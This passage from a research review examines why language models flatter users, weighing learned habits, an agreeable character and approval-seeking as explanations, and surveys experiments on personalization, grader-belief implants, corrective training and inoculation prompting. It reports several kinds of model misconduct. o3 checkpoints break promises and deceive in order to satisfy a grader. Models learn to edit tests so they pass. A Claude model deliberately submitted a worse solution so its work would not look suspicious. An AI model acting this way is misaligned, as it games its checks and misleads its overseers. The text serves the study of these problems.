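| Hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |

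When the models gave personal advice, knowing more about the user made them warmer and less direct, but also much more likely to question how the user had framed the problem. On the moral questions, this information made the models warmer but did not consistently change how they assigned blame.

In debates, personalization had the opposite effect. Kelley and Riedl had the models defend a position, then had a user strongly agree or disagree with it. With a user profile, the model's reply was more open to the user's view in 70.4% of comparisons. The researchers conclude that personalization makes a model more independent when it acts as an adviser and less independent when it acts as a social peer.

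The researchers measured acceptance of framing in the advice tasks and openness in the debates, so they were comparing different qualities as well as different roles. They also count as "peer" a set of scenarios that most people would call advice, in which a user has a long-term goal, such as avoiding injury, and a conflicting preference, such as extreme workouts.

Longer tests used those scenarios and the debates to have Qwen3 235B defend a position over ten rounds. The model gave in more often when its opponent used a profile to argue from personal experience, but a profile alone didn't have this effect. That could be sycophancy, but a vivid argument might also be more persuasive no matter who makes it.

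A single agreeable character explains the warmer tone across advice and moral judgment, but it fits the advice results poorly. The replies that offered more comfort also accepted fewer of the user's assumptions, whereas a general willingness to accommodate people should have increased both.

In debates, models became more open to users whose profiles suggested that they wanted validation. This looks more like a goal than a learned habit, since a model seeking approval would adjust to each evaluator. But the models could also have been showing ordinary tact, or responding to words in the profile such as "anxious" or "agreeable".

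A control experiment on Qwen3 235B suggests that the models' guesses about the user's tastes account for little of the overall effect. The table shows how often the reply in each condition was more open than the generic reply.

| Text added before the user's statement | User agreed | User disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral text | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| Demographic facts only | 74.3% | 83.5% |
| Full profile in the first person | 78.5% | 84.5% |

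Someone's age and job are weak evidence of whether they enjoy agreement, yet mentioning them had nearly the full effect. The model may be responding to any description of a person. A model that seeks approval could have learned that people who introduce themselves want a friendlier conversation, but this rule would be crude, since it hardly distinguishes one person from another.

On factual exam questions, however, personal details did not make the models more sycophantic. The models changed their answers because the user challenged them, regardless of who the user claimed to be.

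### Whether one kind of flattery predicts another

Syco-bench can be used to check whether models that flatter a lot in one test also flatter a lot in others, as they might if one disposition lay behind all sycophancy. It measures whether a model sides with the user against a friend, copies the user's opinions, prefers ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusions. Models differ a great deal within each test, but *The emergence of multiple independent sycophancy benchmarks* (2026) quotes the benchmark's creator, Tim Duffy, as finding the relationships between tests "generally weak". He adds that some of the tests may not measure sycophancy very well.

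Weak correlations between kinds of sycophancy are evidence against a general trait that varies in strength from model to model, but they count less against a goal of winning approval. A model with that goal might agree with a user's opinion but refuse to endorse a delusion, because it expects its developer to disapprove. Training can also weaken the correlations. If one company trains hard against endorsing delusions and another against echoing political opinions, their models' scores will diverge even if both models started with the same desire to please.

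Strong correlations would also be ambiguous. A company that trains against every known form of flattery will have a model that scores low on all of them, while a careless company's model will score high on all of them. The scores would then rise and fall together even if each form were a separate habit, so correlations between models can't easily settle what connects the behaviours inside one model.

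Rankings from different benchmarks are even less reliable. In *SycEval*, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest rate of sycophancy (62.5%), but the lowest, ChatGPT's, was less than six points below it (56.7%). The benchmark also has an unusually broad definition of sycophancy, which includes changing to a correct answer. The models gave in to users in 58.2% of cases, moving to a correct answer in 43.5% of all cases and to a wrong one in 14.7%. The 14.7% figure is closer to what most people mean by sycophancy.

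*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats praise and social sycophancy, on conceptual grounds, as one tendency to affirm the user, which is explicit in praise and implicit when a model accepts the user's framing. This is a sensible way to organise the behaviours, but it doesn't show that one mechanism produces them.

Evidence from inside models differs from one model to another. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained probes to detect either agreement about facts or agreement about opinions, then tested each probe on the other kind. All the probes had an AUC above 0.9 on the kind they were trained to detect, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Switching to the other kind lowered the AUC by only 0.06 or 0.07 in Gemma 3 12B, but by 0.22 or 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B. Agreement about facts and agreement about opinions may therefore be close to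 one thing in Gemma and closer to two in Llama, so a result from one model can't safely be generalized to others.

The same mechanism can produce sycophancy across different sets of questions, at least when the questions share a format. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested this by pruning, which means deleting selected parts of a network. The researchers used two sets of questions to choose what to delete, then tested the pruned model on a third. Its sycophancy score on the third set fell from 52.4 to 31.7, and from 54.7 to 33.6 when they also reworded the user's remarks to sound more natural.

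In the same study, telling the model not to be sycophantic worked much less well. The more forceful of two instructions lowered the score on the third set only to 45.4. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites another team's similar finding that turning a user's statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than an explicit instruction did.

These results don't fit approval-seeking well. An instruction to be candid directly tells the model what somebody wants, so an approval-seeking model should act on it. Rephrasing "I think it's B" as "Is it B?" reveals much less about what anyone wants, but it removes a cue that could trigger a habit. The results therefore favour a habit, though the model may be unable to follow the instruction reliably, or it may assume that the instruction comes from a developer while the user still hopes for agreement.

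### Patterns that separate the explanations

The experiments suggest four patterns to look for when a model takes on unfamiliar work.

| Pattern in the new task | What it favours | What else could produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New tactics that suit this evaluator | Approval as a goal | A broad habit of following known preferences |
| Old flattery, even where it displeases | Learned habits | A goal with mistaken beliefs about the evaluator |
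| The same warm tone for everyone | An agreeable character | A habit with a very common cue |
| Misconduct that no evaluator rewards | A changed self-image | Some other goal, such as power |

New tactics are strong evidence of a goal only if they change with the evaluator. The Llama model that learned about reward models' biases partly meets this standard, because it catered to preferences it had never practised satisfying, but it had only one kind of grader to please. The nine ordinary assistants dealt with many users, but most of the adjustments they made in debates seem not to have required knowing what the particular user liked.

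The hotel chain could run a better test with its safety log by telling one copy of the assistant that the checker rejects empty boxes, and another that the checker gives top marks to boxes left empty with an explanation. If only the first copy invents a temperature, neither a habit of flattery nor a gentle manner explains the difference. A model that has come to see itself as a cheat might do the same, so the chain should also test whether the assistant is dishonest when dishonesty would please nobody.

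## What models do when pleasing the evaluator and helping conflict

An invented temperature in the hotel's safety log satisfies the checker but leaves a warm fridge unnoticed. The explanations for flattery differ most in cases like this, where the answer that wins approval isn't the one that helps. These cases are even more informative if an experimenter can change what the evaluator likes.

Suppose a pharmacist asks an assistant to check a table of doses that contains one mistake, and the assistant checks it twice. The first time, it believes that its evaluator likes brief reassurance. By the second time, it has learned that the evaluator likes long lists of faults. If the assistant seeks approval, it will say the table is correct the first time, then report the mistake the second time along with several it has made up. If it has a habit of reassuring people, it will say the table is correct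 both times. A helpful assistant reports the one mistake both times.

A change in the answer therefore points to approval-seeking, but an unchanged answer could come from either a habit or a wish to help. The experimenter can distinguish those two only if they know that the table contains a mistake.

### Convincing answers and gullible users

Two experiments from 2024 showed that training can increase the approval a model gets without making it more helpful. Both used models that are long out of date.

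Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. Training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programs. Some answers defended a mistake with invented evidence, and some incorrect programs passed the judges' own tests.

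In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly.

A single habit of flattery can't explain that selectivity, but two habits with different cues can. The chatbot might have learned to manipulate users whose messages sound gullible and to answer everyone else normally. A model that wanted high ratings would also treat the two groups differently. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have had to convince the chatbot that gullible-sounding users had started to punish manipulation, then see whether it still manipulated them. Neither team changed what its models believed about the people judging them.

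### Why one new belief is not enough

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, did change such beliefs. Most of their experiments concern a trivial matter of programming style. A Python programmer can build a list with a "comprehension", which fits on one line, or with a "for-loop", which adds the items one at a time. Both work, so a model has little reason to choose one over the other unless somebody else prefers it.

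The obvious experiment is to teach a model that its grader rewards comprehensions and see whether it writes more of them. If it does, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions too and be writing them for the users' sake. The researchers call the second possibility "belief transfer".

The researchers first trained several models to serve one particular authority each, such as the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and then used documents to teach them what a single authority preferred. These attempts failed because each model changed its style by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, a model that served OpenAI's leadership learned that a European regulation favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the regulation, so it wrote comprehensions.

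Belief transfer may partly be a side effect of training, in which learning a new fact about one authority also changes the model's beliefs about another. It can also be sensible. An employee who hears that the auditors insist on a certain format will probably assume that the boss wants it too.

The solution is to give the second authority the opposite preference. The researchers make two copies of the same model. One copy learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. The gap between the copies is then:

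gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

R is the share of answers with the feature f, here comprehensions. G stands for the grader and D for the opposing authority, and the subscripts show what each prefers, with ¬f meaning the alternative to f. Three simple kinds of model would give very different gaps:

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader rewards them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions when the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions | Gap |
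| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeks the grader's approval | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Writes comprehensions by habit | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Does what users prefer | 0% | 100% | −100 points |

A large positive gap is hard to explain as habit or as service to users. A gap near zero is less informative, because the model may be acting from habit, giving both authorities equal weight, or failing to use what it learned.

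Differences in percentages also understate changes near 0% and 100%, so for most comparisons the researchers use log-odds:

Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rise from 1% to 5% is only four percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by about five, as does a rise from 50% to 84%. The two changes are therefore about the same size in log-odds.

### Keeping the conflict out of the prompt

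Describing the two preferences in the prompt would take much less work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives an example. A user asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered "4".

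Prompts like this can show that a model sides with its grader, but a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test and give the answer the testers seem to want. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, leaned towards the grader when the conflict appeared in the user's message. It leaned slightly against the grader after the researchers added a one-line tag that encourages models to think about hidden tests. Because one line can reverse the result, the measurement isn't much use for comparing models.

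The team therefore used synthetic document finetuning. For each combination of authority and preference, they had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, training manuals and transcripts of company meetings. They trained each copy of the tested model on two of these sets, one for each side of the conflict. Besides the choice between comprehensions and loops, the documents covered single or double quotation marks, and whether code should catch errors or stop when they occur.

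The researchers set the grader against users in general, OpenAI's leadership, or EU law, represented by a fictional "Digital Code Clarity Act". They used EU law as a control because they expected models to care about it least.

### Models with a known aim

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three model organisms built from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. One was built to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. To make each one, they told the model to act for one party in tasks where the three disagreed, and kept the runs in which it did so. They then rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own aim, and trained the model on the result.

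On short Python problems, the method identified all three aims. For example, the grader-pleasing model had an 81-point gap over users on comprehensions. The method also worked on the other three sets of tasks for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models.

The user-pleasing model did worse. On those three sets, which included longer programming exercises and moral dilemmas, its average gap slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to the particular model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and its earlier training had taught it to put OpenAI's policies above users' requests. The user-pleasing model also learned its new aim less thoroughly. When the researchers asked the models directly whom they served, it named users 82% of the time, while the other two named their own targets 99% and 94% of the time.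 During development, the grader's lead shrank as the team added training data.

These explanations are reasonable, but the method failed on the model most relevant to flattery. A chatbot that seeks its users' approval resembles the user-pleasing model more than either of the others. If the method can give a result that leans towards the grader for such a model, a similar result for an ordinary assistant wouldn't rule out that the assistant seeks its users' approval.

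Comparing two versions of a model is safer than relying on a single gap. Differences between the sets of documents could tilt any one gap towards one authority, but they would tilt it for both versions. Training the model to please users moved its gap towards users on all four sets of tasks, though not always far enough to change its sign.

The belief training also weakened the aims the researchers wanted to detect. The share of conflicts in which the three models chose their own party's option fell from 67–72% to 37–46%, though they still chose it about three times as often as either other party's.

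### Four snapshots of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved snapshots, from a reinforcement learning run on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints is the released version. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of authorities, all three style questions and both directions of the conflict.

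The researchers tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these put the model in a morally awkward position, such as having a chance to sabotage a script that would shut it down. The researchers included these ten because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. They scored only the style of the model's code, not its decisions.

Averaged over all tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users, the leadership or EU law. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. If the model had simply become more willing to follow any preference in its documents, those gaps should have grown too.

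The increase varied by task. On the short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, the probability that the gap had grown was at least 99% for every opponent. On longer programming exercises it was 60 to 81%. On the moral dilemmas it was 17% when the grader opposed users, so the gap probably shrank in that case. The researchers don't know why the results were weaker on these two sets, though models may have recalled the documents less often there.

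Better recall is the most serious rival explanation for the whole trend. Later checkpoints mentioned the implanted preferences more often in their written reasoning, so they may only have recalled the documents better. When the team counted only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, the average gap in favour of the grader still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7%. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on any of the ten awkward tasks, and none on several, so the check is weaker evidence against this explanation than the probability suggests.

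The researchers also tested whether later checkpoints found some documents harder to believe. A model with more experience of training might accept that a grader checks quotation marks but doubt that OpenAI's executives care about them. The late checkpoint rated the documents as slightly less realistic for all four authorities, with no clear extra drop for those opposed to the grader. The researchers also searched about 80,000 answers from all the models they had tested and found one sign of doubt about the implanted beliefs.

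A harder problem is that the checkpoints rarely mentioned both sides of the conflict. On the four sets of tasks where the researchers measured this, the written reasoning referred almost exclusively to the grader's preferences, rather than those of users, the leadership or EU law. The checkpoints could usually state the other preferences when asked. But a model that uses single quotation marks because it has thought only of the grader hasn't knowingly chosen the grader over users. It may even assume that users like single quotation marks too, in which case its behavior would again involve belief transfer.

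Models can act on beliefs they don't write down, so the absence of a written belief isn't conclusive. Still, the style experiments are stronger evidence that these checkpoints act on beliefs about the grader than that they would knowingly choose pleasing the grader over helping.

### The broken promise

Højmark and colleagues also tested a more serious conflict, in which the model has to finish a piece of code but lacks permission to use the file-editing tool it needs. A supervisor will grant permission only if the model promises never to use the tool. The model can keep its promise and admit that it couldn't finish, or break the promise and complete the work.

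One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task above all else, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The last column gives the result of applying the log-odds formula to these percentages.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
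| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

A habit of finishing tasks would lead the late checkpoint to break the promise under both beliefs. A wish to please OpenAI's leadership would produce the opposite pattern, with more broken promises when the leadership favoured completion. A model that valued honesty would keep its promise under either belief. Only sensitivity to the grader fits all the late checkpoint's results, and the early checkpoint was much less sensitive to it.

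In one case, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader would run tests and that an unfinished program would fail them. It described its plan as deception and carried it out anyway. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't indicate how often the model reasoned this way. But it shows that the model could recall what its developer wanted and still act to satisfy the grader, which most of the style results can't establish.

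The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewards completion. It had done so at about the same rate before it learned from any documents, so this belief didn't make it more dishonest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty cut the rate to 9%, even though the model's documents described the leadership as preferring completion.

For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made any model more likely to keep its word.

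The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The difference between the two beliefs was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one, so the result is less likely to depend on a quirk of the promise task. But the documents described situations similar to these tasks, in which a rule blocks a task and the model can either break the rule in secret or admit failure. A model might not apply the same belief in a situation less like those in the documents.

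### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research independently trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, by rewarding any program that passed its tests. Both models learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. A model can edit tests out of a narrow habit, without taking a grader into account. If it has learned a broader tendency to please the grader, it should also give more weight to the grader's preferences in matters unrelated to cheating.

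The table gives the gap on comprehensions for the short Python problems. The averages cover all three of the grader's opponents.

| Model and comparison | Before training to cheat | After training to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b, average | 33 points | 86 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, grader against users | 29 points | 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5, average | 2 points | 15 points |
| Kimi K2.5, grader against users | 0 points | 7 points |

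The change in gpt-oss-120b is too large to dismiss as noise. Kimi's seven-point change is more doubtful, because each rate comes from a single trained copy. Five runs of one setting on a smaller model produced rates that differed by four to six points, even though the runs shared most of their documents. Seven points isn't far outside that range.

Kimi's weaker result is consistent with Redwood Research's impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less thoroughly. A simpler possible explanation is that the documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company.

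On the other sets of tasks, the models that had learned to cheat mostly leaned further towards pleasing the grader than the originals did. The main exception was Kimi on the promise task, where its gaps were smaller or negative. That estimate is very uncertain, partly because Kimi almost never wrote code that catches errors in that task, whatever it believed about the grader, which left little chance for a preference to show up.

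Before measuring the effects of the cheating, the researchers also checked that the documents hadn't stopped it. After the belief training, the altered gpt-oss-120b still got an impossible test to pass in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the original.

The original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released to the public, had a gap of 33 points, which suggests that favouring a grader isn't confined to unfinished checkpoints or models trained to cheat. But the figure covers only one feature on one set of tasks, and the documents about the grader may have been more convincing than the others, so the increase to 86 is more reliable than the 33 itself.

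### Signs of the grader inside Claude

The o3 checkpoints' written reasoning doesn't fully show how much they attend to graders. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about a grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts, but a judge, itself a language model, labeled them as acting to satisfy one in 39 to 42%. The judge's labels were noisy. Evidence from inside a model could help, and two of Anthropic's system cards, the detailed reports that accompany new models, provide some.

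Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that reads the model's activations. Højmark and colleagues report that the monitor found signs the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, including cases where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Early versions of the model also speculated openly about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to match.

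In the card for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that the model internally distinguished training environments that were easy to exploit from those that were harder, and that this distinction grew stronger during training. According to Digital Applied (2026), a blog that summarised the card, hidden awareness of a grader appeared in about 24% of training episodes in the coding environments most open to cheating, and the model was actively exploiting the grader in 6%. In the other episodes where it showed this awareness, the model may only have expected someone to mark its work.

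Suppressing the model's representations of the grader changed its behaviour, but Anthropic describes the effects as mostly superficial. The model dropped some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, not all of which were clearly desirable, and the researchers saw no marked increase in bad behaviour. They also found that the representations were less active in ordinary use than in training.

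None of this measures what Claude does when its grader rewards something other than what its users want. Højmark and colleagues likewise describe the findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. To measure reward-seeking, Anthropic would need to vary what Claude believes the grader rewards and see whether its answers change to match.

Anthropic rates the misaligned behaviour of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 as similarly low, based on an automated assessment. This is some reassurance, but an approval-seeking model that recognised the assessment would also score well, as the late o3 checkpoint did on honesty when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

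### From code to conversation

Nearly all the evidence from changing models' beliefs comes from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues chose these tasks because companies train models heavily on code, and because tests make it obvious that something is checking the work. They expect reward-seeking to be most pronounced there. Their evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, without the safety training that a finished product receives.

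The closest evidence on a finished assistant comes from the experiment that described the conflict in GPT-5.5's prompt. GPT-5.5, which had been through safety training, shifted clearly towards pleasing the grader when the conflict was described in the developer's instructions, but only weakly when it was described in the user's message. This result is hard to interpret because adding a single line changed it so easily.

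The researchers also allow that a model may behave differently in different settings. It might rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users in ordinary chat, but reason about graders in agentic work, which involves longer tasks with tools and resembles its training. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A late o3 checkpoint could flatter people by habit in conversation and still break a promise to pass a test. Its behaviour with code is a reason to take approval-seeking in chat seriously, but it doesn't establish that flattery in chat has the same cause.

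The method could in principle settle this, and the researchers say it should also work for dispositions other than reward-seeking. But as of early October 2026, no published study appears to have used it on flattery in chat.

Such a study would have trouble separating the evaluator from the person the model is supposed to help, because in a chat the user is often both. In the programming experiments, the grader and the user are different parties, so the documents can give them opposite preferences. If a chat model learns that users rate agreement highly, it may reasonably conclude that agreement is good for them, which is belief transfer again.

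Researchers could avoid this problem by separating what users reward from what serves them. The documents for one copy of a model could describe users who give agreement a thumbs-up but make better decisions after correction. The other copy's documents would describe users who give correction a thumbs-up but do better when the assistant accepts their plan and helps them carry it out. Both copies would then comment on the same plans, each of which a reasonable adviser could either accept or object to. A model that wants thumbs-up should agree in the first case and object in the second, a helpful model should do the reverse, and a model with a habit of agreeing would agree in both.

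The experimenters would also need a model organism that wants users' approval, to confirm that the method can detect such a model in chat. The only one so far is the user-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b, and it leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks when measured with this method.

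## What corrective training removes and what it leaves

OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the previous version. A company that wants to keep its new model has to train the flattery out, and how the flattery changes during that training is evidence about what caused it.

People who call sycophancy hard to remove may mean that it fades slowly, that it persists in settings the training left out, or that the desire for approval behind it remains. Suppose a company retrains its assistant on 5,000 business plans, each paired with a candid review. In the first case, the assistant keeps overpraising business plans through most of the training. In the second, it soon reviews business plans candidly but still overpraises wedding speeches, which the training didn't include. In the third, it is candid about both because it has learned that the company now approves of candour, and it will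 overpraise again once it believes the company has changed its mind.

The company is certain to notice slow change, but it will find the flattery about speeches only if it tests the assistant on speeches. Testing it on more plans or speeches won't expose a surviving motive to seek approval while the assistant believes that candour wins approval.

### What each explanation predicts

If flattery is a set of habits, corrective training should remove it only in situations where the training provides counterexamples, and in others the model treats as similar. Training on candid reviews of business plans might also change how the model reviews a grant application, but probably not how it responds to a user's account of a quarrel.

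An approval-seeking model should change quickly, because it only has to learn what its evaluator now likes. In his Redwood Research essay on the risks of fitness-seeking, Mallen expects such models to need little training data, because they can update their beliefs about what earns reward and infer how to behave. If developers have a record of describing their rewards honestly, he thinks a description in the prompt might be enough. A fast correction is therefore poor evidence that the problem was superficial.

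A little mathematics shows why the motive could survive. Many reinforcement learning algorithms compare the reward for each answer with the average reward for that prompt:

change in weights ∝ (reward − average reward) × ∇ log P(answer | prompt)

Suppose a grader gives 1 to candid answers and 0 to flattering ones, and the model is candid with probability p. In the simplest case, where a single adjustable number sets p, the average push towards candour is proportional to p(1 − p). If the model is candid half the time, p(1 − p) is 0.25. If it is candid 1% of the time, the value is about 0.01, because the model gives few candid answers for training to reinforce. A very strong habit of flattery can therefore change slowly at first. Training on written examples avoids this delay by supplying the candid answers.

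Corrective training stops changing a model once the model always answers candidly. An approval-seeking model that has learned what the grader prefers reaches that point early, and from then on the reward does nothing to weaken the motive behind its answers. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about reward-seeking in general. A model that correctly anticipates its grader earns high reward, so training has no way to penalize the strategy. Such a model can do what the new training asks, so it doesn't have to hide its goal or resist retraining.

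If graders reward pushback, the model might also defeat the purpose by adding a small, harmless objection to every business plan so that the praise around it looks earned. Højmark and colleagues cite a similar case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. A model that had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That was one incident and it didn't involve flattery, but it shows that a model can include a flaw on purpose to influence how an evaluator sees its work. Small objections to business plans would be weaker evidence of a motive, because a model can learn the habit from its training examples.

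If a generally agreeable character produces all of a model's flattery, then training the model to be tougher on business plans should also make it gush less about speeches.

| | Learned habits | Agreeable character | Approval as a goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of change | Depends on the number of counterexamples | Probably gradual | Fast once the model learns the new taste |
| Settings without counterexamples | Old flattery persists | Flattery weakens there too | Depends on what the model thinks the evaluator likes there |
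| If the model then learns that its evaluator likes flattery after all | Stays candid | Stays candid | Flatters again without more training |

Only the last row separates the goal cleanly from the other two, and most experiments on corrective training test only the first two.

### Counterexamples to agreement

In an early attempt at correction, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM, all now long out of date. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. An invented professor agreed or disagreed with each claim at random, and the model learned to give the correct answer whatever the professor thought.

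The researchers removed claims from the training data if the model had got them wrong when nobody gave an opinion. The model couldn't reliably judge those claims, so the right answer would have seemed to match the professor's opinion at random, and the model might have learned to guess. One model with 62 billion parameters was nearly perfect on a later test when trained with this filter but behaved erratically without it.

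Retraining took only 1,000 steps, or about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. Wei and colleagues then tested the models on false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, endorsed by a user who claimed to be a professor of mathematics. Before retraining, the models had mostly agreed with the user. Afterwards, the three larger models almost never did, though the training had included no mathematics. The smallest instead agreed with every false sum, perhaps because it couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

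On political and philosophical questions with no correct answer, the models repeated the user's opinion only 4.7 to 10.0% less often. This looks like a habit that weakened where new questions resembled the counterexamples, since the sums had nearly the same format as the training data, including the professor. But the training rewarded accuracy, which is no guide when there is no right answer, so a model that wanted approval could also have treated the two kinds of question differently. The Flan-PaLM models had also been trained to follow instructions using example answers rather than raters' judgments, so they are not an ideal test of what training on approval leaves behind.

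Retraining in one setting can also affect behavior in another. Anthropic tried two corrections on models that had progressed from political flattery to editing their own reward. Training against a preference model that favoured helpful, honest and harmless answers did not significantly affect the tampering. Training away the flattery substantially reduced both the tampering and the models' attempts to cover it up, but some tampering remained.

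Independent habits can't explain the drop in reward editing, and a simple wish for reward doesn't explain it well either. A model with that wish would have learned that flattery no longer increased its reward, but it would still have had a reason to edit the reward directly. The retraining may have weakened a general tendency to cheat, or the model may have concluded that its supervisors had become stricter about everything.

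### Learning to ignore an opinion

If a model already answers well when the user has no opinion, developers can use those answers to correct its sycophancy, without a separate set of correct answers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then trained the model to give the same answer when the user added a remark such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

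A second version of the method trains the activations instead of the words:

loss = average of ‖h(with opinion) − h₀(without opinion)‖²

Here h is the retrained model's activations and h₀ is the original model's. The average covers every layer, but only the text after the user's remark, where the two prompts match.

The team tested five Google models on exam questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided that answer, with direct preference optimization (DPO) included for comparison. Here, DPO trained the model to prefer the answer it gave without hearing the user's opinion over the one it gave after hearing it.

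| Model | Before | Trained on words | Trained on activations | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Training on words helped every model and changed its accuracy on ordinary questions by less than two percentage points. Gemini had little room to improve, because it got about 10% of the questions wrong even when nobody suggested an answer. DPO was the best method for the smallest model but made Gemini considerably worse. Using answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, hurt Gemini even more, cutting its accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 66.4% and making it follow wrong suggestions more often.

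The training and test questions came from different collections, but all were multiple-choice questions for which a user suggested an answer. The results therefore show that training can weaken the model's response to this cue, but not whether it affects praise, personal advice or reports on the model's own work.

Irpan and colleagues also examined the activations inside Gemma 3 4B. As training on output text made the model's answers with and without a user's opinion in the prompt more alike, the activations behind those answers became less alike. The model had learned to write the candid answer without learning to process the question as if the user had given no opinion. Any correction that scores only the text, including a penalty for sycophancy, allows this because an acceptable answer gets the same score however the model produces it.

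The growing distance could mean that the model still wants to please but that this no longer affects these answers. It could equally mean that the model has become better at noticing opinions so that it can discount them. Distance alone can't distinguish the two, because it measures how much the activations differ, not what the difference represents.

Training the activations directly reduced sycophancy by about as much as training on words. Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested answer 64% of the time after training, compared with 86% when the researchers copied the opinion-free activations straight into it. Even perfect activation training would mainly stop the user's opinion from influencing the later processing of this kind of question. An approval-seeking model would then lack the information it needed to please the user on these questions, but the training could leave its drive for approval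 intact.

### Asking for flattery during training

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning flattery. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training should do less to make it the model's default. Anthropic used the same idea in experiments where giving a model permission to cheat prevented wider misconduct.

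In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy by training Gemma 2B, a small model, on problems about greatest common divisors. In every training example, the user proposed a correct solution, and the model praised the user, confirmed the solution and worked through the problem. After training, the model also confirmed wrong solutions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had conjectured that a model could learn to agree too readily from users who were right. This model did, though it learned from example answers rather than ratings.

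Most of the instructions that presented the user's solution as correct reduced this sycophancy, both on the same kind of problem and on other tasks, though they usually slightly lowered accuracy on the trained problems. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Telling the trained model at test time that the user might be wrong helped only slightly.

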